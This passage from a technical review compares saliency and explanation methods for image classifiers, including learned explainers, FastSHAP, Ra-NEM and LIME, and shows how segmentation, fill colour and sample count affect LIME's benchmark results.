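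The smoothness term is again the total variation, but with absolute differences. Without it, the explainer could lower the loss with speckled adversarial masks like the one for the tabby cat.

Stalder and colleagues did not test these predictions by removing one loss term at a time. In their closest experiment, they trained the same architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, which produced sharp masks that spread beyond the objects.

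### Results on VOC-2007 and COCO-2014

The other baselines were Grad-CAM, RISE, and two methods that optimise a new mask for each image, Extremal Perturbations and iGOS++. Stalder and colleagues described LIME as related work but did not use it as a baseline.

One test compared the masks with outlines that people had drawn around the objects in 210 images from VOC-2007 and 1,000 from COCO-2014. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct pixels, followed by the intersection over union, also as a percentage.

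| Dataset and classifier | Blank mask | Full mask | Grad-CAM | RISE | Dabkowski and Gal's loss | Stalder's explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG-16 | 66.3 / 0 | 33.7 / 33.7 | 70.5 / 28.8 | 57.0 / 28.6 | 59.6 / 39.9 | 74.6 / 38.0 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 66.3 / 0 | 33.7 / 33.7 | 68.5 / 30.8 | 57.4 / 28.4 | 50.8 / 36.5 | 73.6 / 34.2 |
| COCO, VGG-16 | 70.4 / 0 | 29.6 / 29.6 | 66.3 / 25.6 | 52.4 / 25.5 | 39.2 / 31.2 | 69.9 / 31.6 |
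| COCO, ResNet-50 | 70.4 / 0 | 29.6 / 29.6 | 67.3 / 24.8 | 55.1 / 26.0 | 41.4 / 30.8 | 65.3 / 27.4 |

The explainer had the most correct pixels of any method on VOC-2007. On COCO-2014, a blank mask beat every method on that measure because about 70% of the pixels are background. A mask covering the whole image scored higher on overlap than Grad-CAM and RISE in all four comparisons, and it also beat the explainer on COCO-2014 with ResNet-50. Stalder and colleagues included the blank and full masks as sanity checks and noted that some measures favour very small or very large masks. They also found it harder to train an explainer for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16 on COCO-2014.

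Another test used the classifier's own output, so it is more relevant to faithfulness. On photographs of cats, VGG-16 gave "cat" an average probability of 72.8%. With only the explainer's "cat" region visible, the average was 60.6%, and with only its "dog" region visible, it was 6.3%. The figures for Grad-CAM were 43.7% and 9.0%. RISE distinguished the two classes poorly, with 49.6% and 41.9%. The explainer's masks preserved more of the correct class's probability than Grad-CAM's in four of the five classes tested. However, the explainer's training had included almost the same task, in which it learned to keep the pixels that let this classifier recognise the class on a black background. Grad-CAM has no such training.

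### True labels and object outlines

An explainer trained on true labels might learn to mark cats whether or not the classifier uses those pixels, and a test based on object outlines would still give it a high score. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025), a position paper, makes a related point about using saliency maps to outline objects. The maps are meant to show what the classifier based its decision on, which need not be the whole object. Stalder and colleagues accept that the evidence may be only a face, not the whole body, but they consider several overlap measures together a useful standard assessment.

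They used true labels so that the explainer could learn masks for objects that the classifier misses, and because using the classifier's predictions would require choosing a probability threshold. They say the choice between labels and predictions makes little difference if the classifier is nearly always right on the training images, as they say theirs were, but they give no figures.

As evidence, the paper shows the strongest class masks for eight random VOC-2007 photographs per classifier. One photograph contained no bottle, but the explainer marked an area as "bottle", and VGG-16 gave that class a probability of more than 60%. This suggests that the explainer follows the classifier's mistakes. But the two networks learned from the same photographs, so they may have independently mistaken the same object for a bottle.

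The train photographs are better evidence that the explainer shows what the classifier used, rather than just outlining objects. It marked the tracks as well as the train. The other methods did too, including Grad-CAM, which works directly from the classifier's activations and gradients, so the classifier probably did use the tracks.

But Stalder and colleagues partly concede the objection. They suggest that when the strongest mask doesn't match the classifier's top class, the explainer "might have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier itself". If the classifier missed a dog, a neat mask of the dog doesn't explain the classifier's output. Such cases may not be rare, since VGG-16 found only 63.9% of the true labels on the VOC-2007 test images and 45.4% on those from COCO-2014.

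A direct test would be to train a second explainer on the classifier's predictions and compare it with the first on images the classifier gets wrong. Stalder and colleagues did not do this or count how often the masks followed the classifier's errors. Their examples show that the explainer can mark evidence outside the object, but not that it does so reliably.

### FastSHAP

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains an explainer to estimate Shapley values, using the classifier's scores instead of true labels. A patch's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is its average contribution to the score over every order in which the patches could be revealed. In the husky example, the head adds 0.5 if it appears before the snow and 0.6 if it appears after, so its Shapley value is 0.55. The snow adds 0.2 if it appears before the head and 0.3 if it appears after, so its value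 is 0.25.

These are the same weights that LIME produced when all the copies counted equally, but the two methods can disagree when three or more patches interact. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the scores for the full and the empty image, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. LIME has no such constraint, and its surrogate predicted 0.875 for the full photograph instead of 0.9.

KernelSHAP, an earlier method, estimates Shapley values much as LIME finds its weights, by fitting a linear model to altered copies of one image. The difference is in how much each copy counts. For n patches, a copy with s of them visible has the weight

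ω = (n − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose s patches from n) · s · (n − s) ]

With ten patches, a copy that shows one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that shows five has about 0.0014. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as more of the image is hidden.

KernelSHAP has to repeat the fit for every image. FastSHAP trains one network φ on the same regression problem across many images:

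L(θ) = average over x and S of [ vₓ(S) − vₓ(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x; θ) ]²

Here vₓ(S) is the classifier's score for image x with only the patches in S visible, vₓ(∅) is its score with nothing visible, and θ is the network's parameters. The sum runs over the patches in S, and the training program draws each S with a probability proportional to ω. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network learns to estimate Shapley values without any true ones to train on. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) says that FastSHAP makes the values add up correctly by either adjusting the network's outputs or adding a penalty to the loss.

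In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) compared FastSHAP with KernelSHAP and three gradient methods on six datasets, using ResNet50 classifiers. For each method, they used calibration images to set a score threshold so that the superpixels above it should be enough to preserve the classifier's label about 95% of the time. The table gives the average share of the image that each method kept; a smaller share is better.

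| Dataset | FastSHAP | KernelSHAP | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 0.244 | 0.945 | 0.659 |
| Playing cards | 0.658 | 0.989 | 0.932 |
| Dogs and cats | 0.361 | 0.955 | 0.461 |
| Imagenette | 0.367 | 0.955 | 0.561 |
| Flowers 102 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.790 |
| Oxford pets | 0.566 | 0.959 | 0.670 |

FastSHAP needed the smallest region on five of the six datasets. It did poorly on Flowers 102, possibly because that dataset has only 1,020 training images for 102 kinds of flower. Alkhatib and Lowry did not test LIME. KernelSHAP, the most similar method they tested, kept nearly the whole image on every dataset. They do not say how many altered copies it used, so it may have had too few.

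The comparison applies one threshold to all the images, which also favours methods whose scores have a similar scale from image to image. When Alkhatib and Lowry standardised the scores within each image, FastSHAP's lead on dogs and cats nearly vanished, at 0.283 against 0.305 for the plain gradient. On Animals 10 its lead remained large, at 0.268 against 0.583.

A separate explainer can also be less accurate than one built into the classifier. Alkhatib and colleagues designed ViaSHAP, a classifier that estimates Shapley values and then adds them up to make its prediction. On CIFAR-10, they added and removed the top-ranked features and found ViaSHAP's own values more accurate than FastSHAP's estimates for the same network. But ViaSHAP has to replace the existing classifier, so it cannot explain one already in use.

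### Training on the insertion and deletion scores

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) introduced Ra-NEM, a masking network that learns directly from the scores researchers use to evaluate saliency maps. Computing the full insertion curve for each training image would take far too long, so the program picks a few values of k, the number of pixels to keep, at random. For each value, it shows the classifier only the k highest-ranked pixels and adjusts the masking network to raise the probability of the class the classifier had ranked first. It fills the hidden pixels with black, blur or noise, chosen at random.

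Choosing the top k pixels is an all-or-nothing step, which gives the network no gradient to learn from. Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores before ranking them. When it computes the gradient, it also treats each pixel's selection as a smooth function of how far its score is from the cut-off.

Møller and colleagues tested nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so a higher result is better. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

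| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.484 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.321 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.313 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.254 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but only fifth on VGG16, even though it was trained to optimise this score. According to Møller and colleagues, it probably ranked lower there because, once trained, it predicts each map without optimising it for the individual image, so it sometimes marks the wrong area. RISE and LIME both observe how the classifier responds to altered copies of the individual image, but LIME was not among the nine methods.

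When a method is trained on the same score used to evaluate it, a high score mainly shows that the training worked and carried over to new images. It is not independent evidence of faithfulness, because the network can learn to exploit flaws in the score, such as the classifier's odd responses to partly blank images. LIME's R² has the same limitation, since it is usually computed on the same altered copies of the image that LIME's weights were chosen to fit.

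Møller and colleagues reply that Ra-NEM learned from three fills and from random numbers of visible pixels. In one of their side experiments, a network trained only with noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the full version's 0.468, even though the evaluation used black and blurred fills it had never seen in training. Ra-NEM's advantage therefore does not come from adapting to one particular fill.

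Møller and colleagues' other checks are less independent. On ResNet50, removing the 16.8% of the input that Ra-NEM ranked highest was enough to change the label, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but this is nearly another deletion test with black fill. Ra-NEM's maps also changed when they scrambled the classifier's weights. However, the masking network takes the classifier's internal features as input, so scrambling would disrupt its maps even if it had only learned to outline objects.

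### Training time compared with queries

Stalder and colleagues needed up to 12 hours to train an explainer on VOC-2007 and up to two days on COCO-2014. For VGG-16, the trained explainer produced masks for 210 VOC-2007 photographs in 8 seconds, while RISE took an hour and a quarter. Grad-CAM took 11 seconds and needed no training, so speed is a reason to prefer an explainer to LIME or RISE but not to Grad-CAM.

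Neither Stalder and colleagues nor Møller and colleagues timed LIME, but their times for RISE allow a rough estimate. RISE took about 21.6 seconds per photograph in the 2022 experiment. If it used 4,000 masks, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' experiments on VGG16, LIME's 1,000 queries would take about 5.4 seconds. Twelve hours of training would then save time only after about 8,000 photographs. Ra-NEM took 980 seconds to train for VGG16 on a newer graphics card, where RISE took 16.6 seconds per photograph. By the same reasoning, training Ra-NEM would save time after about 240 photographs.

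These estimates leave out the time LIME needs for segmentation and regression. They also assume that the classifier stays the same, because each new classifier needs a newly trained explainer. For someone examining a handful of decisions, LIME is quicker overall. It also needs only the classifier's outputs, while Ra-NEM and the networks of Stalder and of Dabkowski and Gal need the classifier's gradients during training. FastSHAP can be trained without them because it uses the classifier's scores only as targets.

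### Learned maps compared with LIME

*Bounded logit attention* (Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer, 2021) compared learned maps directly with LIME's. Its explainer, BLA, is a small module inside the classifier. The module gives each cell in the classifier's last feature map, a 7 by 7 grid, a score of at most zero. During training, it turns the scores into weights. After training, the classifier uses only the cells that score exactly zero, so the number of selected cells can vary between images.

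The final classification therefore depends only on the selected cells, and in that limited sense the explanation is guaranteed to be faithful. Like Grad-CAM's cells, the selected cells do not show which pixels mattered.

Baumhauer and colleagues tested the maps using LIME as the reference. They divided each 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, matching the grid of cells. They then covered 1,000 random combinations of patches, recorded the output of the classifier without the module, and fitted a linear model by least squares. The linear model gave one LIME weight per patch, and they compared these weights with the values in the learned maps and in Grad-CAM's maps. The table gives the average rank correlations.

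| Photographs | LIME and BLA | LIME and Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 120 dog breeds | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 200 bird species | 0.37 | 0.08 |

Baumhauer and colleagues concluded that BLA was about as faithful as Grad-CAM on the first two datasets and considerably more faithful on the birds. This conclusion holds only if LIME reliably shows what the classifier used. The correlations are moderate at best, and part of the disagreement may be noise in LIME's weights. The researchers did not report running LIME twice on the same photographs, which would have shown how high a correlation was possible.

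The two sets of maps also came from slightly different classifiers. LIME explained the original classifier, while BLA explained a version whose final layer Baumhauer and colleagues had retrained together with the BLA module. Some of the disagreement between LIME and BLA may therefore reflect a real difference between the classifiers.

In a separate survey, 62 volunteers saw pairs of maps and judged which of two systems behaved more reasonably. They chose BLA over Grad-CAM in 71% of comparisons, chose Grad-CAM in 14%, and had no preference in the rest. The survey did not include LIME, and like other preference tests, it measured appeal rather than understanding.

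## What the choice of superpixels does to LIME's explanations

LIME can mark only the patches that a segmentation algorithm has already cut out, so its explanation for the same classifier and image can change with the algorithm. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* measured this effect on scanned pages. With the rest of the procedure unchanged, replacing Quickshift, the LIME software's default, with SLIC raised the agreement between repeated runs from 0.432 to 0.792, where 1 means the same ranking every time. Experiments on photographs, blood cells and artificial images have found similarly large effects, so a poor result for LIME may apply only to the segmentation method tested.

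### How the algorithms divide an image

Quickshift links each pixel to another that is close to it in colour and position and has more pixels similarly close to it. Pixels whose links lead to the same densest spot form a superpixel. Users can limit the length of each link, but they cannot set the number of superpixels.

With SLIC, users choose the number. For k superpixels in an image of N pixels, the starting centres are S = √(N/k) pixels apart, or about 32 for 50 superpixels in a 224-by-224 image. Each pixel joins the centre with the smallest distance:

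D = √( d꜀² + (dₛ/S)² · m² )

Here d꜀ is the difference in colour, dₛ is the distance in pixels, and m sets how much position counts. Suppose that S is 32 and a pixel lies between two centres. One is 16 pixels away and differs in colour by 4, while the other is 24 pixels away and has the same colour as the pixel. With m = 10, the combined distances are 6.4 and 7.5, so the pixel joins the nearer centre. With m = 5, they are 4.7 and 3.8, so it joins the centre of its own colour. Raising m therefore makes the patches more compact, but they follow the colours less closely.

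Felzenszwalb segmentation joins neighbouring groups of pixels when the difference across their border is small compared with the differences inside them, so a plain wall may become one large superpixel while a patterned carpet breaks into dozens. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) note in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* that this algorithm gives no direct control over the number or size of superpixels.

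An example in the documentation of scikit-image, a software library, runs all three algorithms on the same picture. Felzenszwalb segmentation produces 194 superpixels, SLIC 196 and Quickshift 695, though the counts depend on the settings. At these counts, LIME's usual five highlighted patches would cover on average about 2.6% of the picture with SLIC and 0.7% with Quickshift.

### Scanned documents

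The document study used a ResNet-50 classifier trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. The researchers explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. They filled hidden regions with black.

They also tried alternatives to superpixels. One used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, and another divided the page into a grid. The rest kept the text boxes whole and divided the remaining area with a grid. Consistency in the table is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page.

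| Segmentation | Consistency | Surrogate R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
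| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone had the best insertion and deletion scores, which the researchers attributed to the regions matching the structure of a document. But the plain 4×4 grid beat SLIC on everything except deletion, even though it cuts through words and tables. It has only 16 regions, so the number of regions may matter as much as their shape. Consistency fell steadily as the grids became finer, and the three finest grids were less consistent than SLIC. The researchers also found that pages with more segments needed more altered copies before repeated runs agreed.

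The insertion score for text boxes may have another advantage. The paper does not explain what happens to the area outside the boxes. If it stays visible throughout, the insertion test for text boxes starts from a page with margins and ruled lines, while the other tests start from solid black.

### A better fit with a worse ranking

Quickshift had a higher R² than SLIC and a slightly better deletion score, but it did much worse on consistency and insertion. Its deletion score is weak evidence because the order in which segments were removed made almost no difference. Removing its top-ranked segments first gave an area of 0.073, and the insertion score implies that removing its lowest-ranked segments first would have given 0.080. The classifier's score probably collapsed as soon as black fragments appeared anywhere on the page. For SLIC the two figures are 0.089 and 0.374, so its ranking did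 carry information about the classifier.

R² can rise simply because the image is divided into more segments. The surrogate has one weight per segment, and a model with more weights fits random fluctuations more closely. If 1,000 scores were pure noise, an ordinary linear model with 50 weights would still have an average R² of about 0.05, and one with 300 weights would have an average of about 0.30. The researchers fitted the surrogate without a penalty on large weights, and they do not describe testing it on altered copies of the image that were not used to fit it.

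The results for the finer grids suggest that this happened. Between the 10×10 and the 30×10 grid, R² rose from 0.244 to 0.285 while consistency and insertion got worse. Quickshift's advantage over SLIC could have the same cause if Quickshift cut the pages into many more pieces.

A surrogate can also fit well with few regions and still rank them badly. Using each text box as a region and the rest of the page as one more gave the highest R² in the study (0.571) but the worst deletion score (0.359). Reversing the ranking would have improved both the deletion and insertion scores. Hiding the rest of the page turns the whole background black, a change so large that a single weight for it could account for much of the variation in the classifier's scores, even if the text boxes were ranked in the wrong order.

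### A shortcut that SLIC obscured

Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry identification codes that are typical of their category. Earlier studies found that classifiers often rely on these codes and become much less accurate when the codes are covered. One of those studies also concluded that standard LIME explanations did not reveal this reliance.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* reports that LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of the 60 pages checked. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC placed the code among its top five segments only 5 times. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, so an analyst who looked at the usual five highlighted segments would have missed it. The researchers attribute this to the code being small and SLIC merging it with the surrounding paper.

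The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because the researchers selected the 15 pages by the text-box result, which excludes any page where only SLIC picked out the code. They also do not report covering the code on these 15 pages to confirm that the classifier needed it.

### Photographs with similar numbers of segments

To separate the effect of the segments' shape from that of their number, researchers have to keep the number roughly constant. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based*, did this by comparing a grid of 49 squares with SLIC set to 49 superpixels. They split LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE into interchangeable steps and tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. Their score is insertion minus deletion, in percentage points, and higher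 is better. The columns below differ only in how a method turns the classifier's outputs into scores for the segments.

| Segments | LIME | KernelSHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 grid | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| SLIC | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, scores blended across borders | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Replacing squares with superpixels added between 2.2 and 2.9 points, while the largest difference between methods within any row was 1.2 points. Blending the scores of neighbouring segments near their borders, which gives each pixel its own value, added a little more. Each figure is an average over several ways of choosing the altered copies, including some that work badly, so the differences are more informative than the absolute scores.

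*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaced the traditional segmentation algorithms with SAM (Segment Anything Model), a large network trained to outline objects. For comparison, the researchers adjusted three traditional algorithms, SLIC, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb, to produce about as many segments as SAM, which averaged 21 per image. They then used LIME to explain an EfficientNet classifier's predictions on 100 selected ImageNet photographs. The table counts the photographs whose predicted label changed when they removed the segments LIME had marked, and those whose label stayed the same when only those segments were visible.

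| Segmentation | Label changed after removal | Label kept by marked patches alone | Share of image marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 | 77 | 17% |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 15% |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 12% |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 12% |

SAM's advantage was large in the removal test and small in the preservation test. Its explanations also covered more of the image, which makes both tests easier, but only by two percentage points compared with SLIC. When Knab and colleagues tried three modified versions of LIME's calculation, the counts for a given segmentation changed by at most four.

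They also asked 87 people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. SAM's averaged 4.16 and Quickshift's 1.99, the lowest of the five algorithms in the survey. These ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness, because SAM tends to outline whole objects, so almost any segment LIME chooses will look sensible. If a classifier recognised a dog by its collar and SAM outlined the dog and collar together, LIME would mark the whole dog. The researchers warn that SAM may do worse than traditional algorithms where finding meaningful features takes specialist knowledge.

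Users can also outline regions by hand, as *LIMEcraft* (2021) proposes, partly because noise in an image changes the size and shape of automatic superpixels and therefore the areas LIME marks. Hand-drawn regions avoid this problem, but they limit the explanation to features the user already suspected.

### Overlap with areas marked by people

Schallner and colleagues compared the patches LIME marked with areas a person had marked as relevant. They trained a ResNet50 to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells, and it classified 96.4% of the test images correctly. From the infected cells they chose 100 images with a single visible sign of malaria, of which the network classified 85 correctly. For each of the 85, they measured how well LIME's top superpixel overlapped with the marked area, using the Jaccard coefficient (intersection over union).

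| Segmentation | Average overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.523 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| SLIC | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.979 | 0.006 |

Compact-Watershed grows compact patches outwards from chosen starting points. Tuning improved Quickshift by 0.37, about four times the remaining gap between it and Compact-Watershed. Someone who compared the two using only the default settings would have blamed the Quickshift algorithm for a problem that mostly came from its settings.

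The highest scores are surprising, because an average overlap of 0.979 means that a superpixel matched a hand-marked area almost perfectly on nearly every image. The numbers would make more sense if the calculation also counted background pixels that neither LIME nor the person had marked. If each marks 200 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image and they agree on 100 of them, the Jaccard coefficient is 100/300, or 0.33. Adding the 9,700 pixels that neither marked to the 100 that both marked gives 98% agreement across the image. Counting unmarked pixels in this way would favour any algorithm that produces small patches, as Compact-Watershed does.

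Even if the scores are correct, they measure only the plausibility of the explanations. Schallner and colleagues tuned the algorithms to maximise agreement with the marked areas, and nobody knows whether the network used exactly those areas. They also caution that Compact-Watershed might do worse when the relevant features are large and uneven.

### Networks with known evidence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, removed this uncertainty by setting a network's weights by hand. Artificial images alone would not have been enough, because in one of their experiments a trained network classified every image correctly while ignoring the central object they had intended as evidence. Their hand-built network counts the pixels of several colours and reports the most common colour. Every pixel of the winning colour counts equally for the answer, every pixel of a rival colour counts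 against it, and the background has no effect.

They scored each map with an F-score. Precision is the share of the map's total weight that falls on pixels the network used, and recall is how fully the map covers those pixels. Suppose a shape has 100 pixels and LIME correctly selects the superpixel that contains it, but the superpixel has 300 pixels. Recall is 1, but precision is one third because the superpixel is too big, so the F-score is only 0.5.

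LIME failed to reach an F-score of 0.5 with Felzenszwalb segmentation. It passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6 with Quickshift, and passed at both levels with SAM. Grad-CAM passed at 0.5 for evidence in favour of the class, after the researchers blurred the correct answer to suit its smooth maps. The artificial images contained simple coloured shapes, which are probably easier for SAM to outline than the evidence in a real photograph. A failure shows that a method with those settings is unreliable in at least one case, but a pass is weak evidence about other networks.

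Zhang and colleagues then checked whether insertion and deletion ranked eight methods correctly. They made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, to imitate how a trained classifier reacts to unfamiliar images. LIME, here with Quickshift, came first when they compared the maps with the true evidence, but third on both insertion and deletion. Grad-CAM came last on the true evidence and fourth on insertion. The insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one, with a rank correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.47 for deletion. Without the erratic responses, the correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.61. LIME can therefore score low on insertion because of the test as well as the segmentation.

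### Gradients in place of LIME's regression

An explanation made of superpixels does not have to use LIME's altered copies. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, kept LIME's style of presentation but replaced its calculation. SWAG (Superpixels Weighted by Average Gradients) runs guided backpropagation once, which gives every pixel a value M, and averages those values within each superpixel R:

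E(R) = (1/|R|) · Σ M(pixel), summed over the pixels in R

where |R| is the number of pixels. The standard version starts with 300 SLIC superpixels. In a variant, the algorithm forms superpixels from the gradient values instead of the image's colours, so that their borders separate areas of high and low importance to the network. The table gives deletion scores on ImageNet and the average time per image.

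| Method | VGG16 deletion | ResNet50 deletion | VGG16 seconds | ResNet50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.105 | 0.125 | 5.80 | 4.76 |
| RISE | 0.116 | 0.124 | 13.19 | 17.48 |
| SWAG, colour superpixels | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SWAG, gradient superpixels | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

SWAG with colour superpixels was 26 to 48 times as fast as LIME and had better deletion scores. However, when Hartley and colleagues ran LIME with 50 gradient superpixels, its scores improved to 0.082 on VGG16 and 0.099 on ResNet50, better than SWAG's with colour superpixels. LIME with 50 SLIC superpixels scored 0.107 and 0.126, almost the same as with Quickshift. Switching to gradient superpixels thus improved LIME's scores more than replacing its regression with averaged gradients did.

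The drawback of gradient superpixels is that LIME then needs access to the network's internals, and the segmentation already contains part of the explanation. SWAG's lead over LIME may also be partly due to its use of 300 smaller superpixels, because its deletion score improved as the number of superpixels rose. Beyond 200 to 300 superpixels, however, SWAG became worse at locating the object.

The choice of saliency calculation still matters. With the same colour superpixels, averaging the plain gradient instead of guided backpropagation gave 0.134 on VGG16 and 0.190 on ResNet50. The ResNet50 result was no better than the 0.188 from scoring superpixels by the strength of their edges, which doesn't depend on the classifier.

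Averaging the same pixel values into patches can reverse a result. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the guided backpropagation values scored 0.074 on deletion as single pixels and a worse 0.119 when SWAG averaged them into patches. Hartley and colleagues also used ROAR, the test with retraining, on Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog breeds. There the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.435 for the single pixels and 0.320 for the patches, compared with 0.364 for LIME and 0.344 for Grad-CAM. ROAR is known to give blurry maps better scores, which may explain part of this reversal.

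Stanford Dogs with ResNet50 was also the only combination of dataset and network on which LIME had the best deletion score among the methods that mark regions. LIME scored 0.107, and the SWAG versions scored between 0.110 and 0.123. Hartley and colleagues suggested that LIME's superpixels matched the dogs' heads better, whereas SWAG concentrated on the eyes and mouth.

### The fill colour and the number of copies

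The effect of the fill colour is easiest to see for a classifier that simply multiplies each pixel value by a coefficient λ and adds up the results. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's weight for superpixel J then approaches

β(J) = Σ λᵤ · (xᵤ − fillᵤ), summed over the pixels u in J

where xᵤ is the original value and fillᵤ its replacement. Take a superpixel of two pixels with values of 0.8 and 0.6 and coefficients of 0.3 and 0.2. With black fill, the weight is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. With the default fill, the superpixel's mean of 0.7, it is 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. The classifier and the superpixel are the same, but the superpixel looks important in one explanation and irrelevant in the other.

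A fill can also be wrong by an amount too small to see. In AttributionLab, the true background had a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. Integrated gradients failed the faithfulness test with black as its reference colour but passed with the true background colour. Occlusion had the same problem. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with LIME, whose weights also depend on the fill.

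The number of copies can change which method wins. With 49 segments and randomly chosen copies, Pihlgren and Främling obtained these averages for insertion minus deletion:

| Altered copies | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 | 24.1 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 25.6 |

With 50 copies, RISE's simple averages were far better than LIME. LIME has to estimate 49 weights and an intercept, so with 50 copies it has none left over to average out the noise. With 400 copies LIME was slightly ahead, and with thousands there was little difference. But even with thousands, LIME reached only 18.2 when Pihlgren and Främling used mainly copies with very few or nearly all of the segments hidden.

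More superpixels require more copies, but no formula gives a practical number. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's weights stabilize with enough copies, but the number that their proof guarantees is enough grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. They describe this guarantee as poor for large numbers of superpixels, and LIME may well need far fewer copies in practice.

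### Conditions for a fair LIME baseline

A comparison with LIME should state the segmentation algorithm and its settings, the average number of segments, the fill colour and the number of copies. It should also show that repeated runs agree. If they do not, researchers can add copies or use fewer segments before concluding that LIME is inaccurate.

Reported settings can still be unsuitable, so researchers should tune LIME as carefully as the method they are promoting, using images that are not in the final test. On the scanned documents, tuning for the highest R² would have selected the segmentation with the worst deletion score. Tuning for overlap with marked areas, as in the malaria study, favours explanations that match people's expectations. Insertion minus deletion is a better target, but the final comparison then needs a different measure, or LIME will have the same unfair advantage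 as an explainer network trained on the measure used to test it.

A random ranking of the same segments would be a useful control. If LIME scores no better than the random ranking, its weights add nothing. If both score badly, the problem is more likely to be the segments or the fill.

Few of the comparisons with LIME meet these conditions. ABELE may have beaten LIME on digits and skin lesions because the superpixels were unsuitable, and RISE may have done better on ImageNet partly because it used more altered copies of each image. LIME's good results need the same scrutiny, because when it does well with SAM, the result is partly due to a segmentation model that has no access to the classifier.

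## Which explanation people prefer: Grad-CAM and LIME on LEGO bricks

When ten people chose which explanation made them trust a LEGO brick classifier more, they picked Grad-CAM over LIME 80% of the time. Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020) report this result in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, one of the few experiments in which people compared the two methods directly. It is weak evidence about which method explains better, because the participants did not know what the network had predicted and many of its predictions were wrong.

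### The network and its maps

The study was Cian's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, with van Gemert and Lengyel as mentors. The network had to identify which of 85 types of brick were visible in a photograph of 1 to 10 bricks, making a separate yes-or-no decision for each type. It learned from 1,636 photographs with varied lighting and backgrounds.

With an ordinary loss function, the network soon predicted "absent" for every brick type, because most types are absent from any one photograph. Cian and colleagues therefore weighted a missed brick 22 times as heavily as a false alarm. After 40 passes through the training images, 84.71% of the network's present-or-absent predictions were correct.

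A program that always answered "absent" would do better than the network, which got 13 of the 85 labels wrong in an average photograph. At most 10 of the 85 types can be present in a photograph, so the program would get at most 10 labels wrong, an accuracy of at least 88.2%.

The low score is partly due to the weighting. When a miss counts 22 times as much as a false alarm, the best policy is to answer "present" whenever the probability is above 1/23, or about 4%. The network may therefore have found many of the bricks, but it must also have raised many false alarms. Even if every photograph had contained 10 types and the network had found them all, its 13 errors would have been false alarms, and only 10 of its 23 "present" answers (43%) would have been right. With fewer types per photograph, the share would have been lower.

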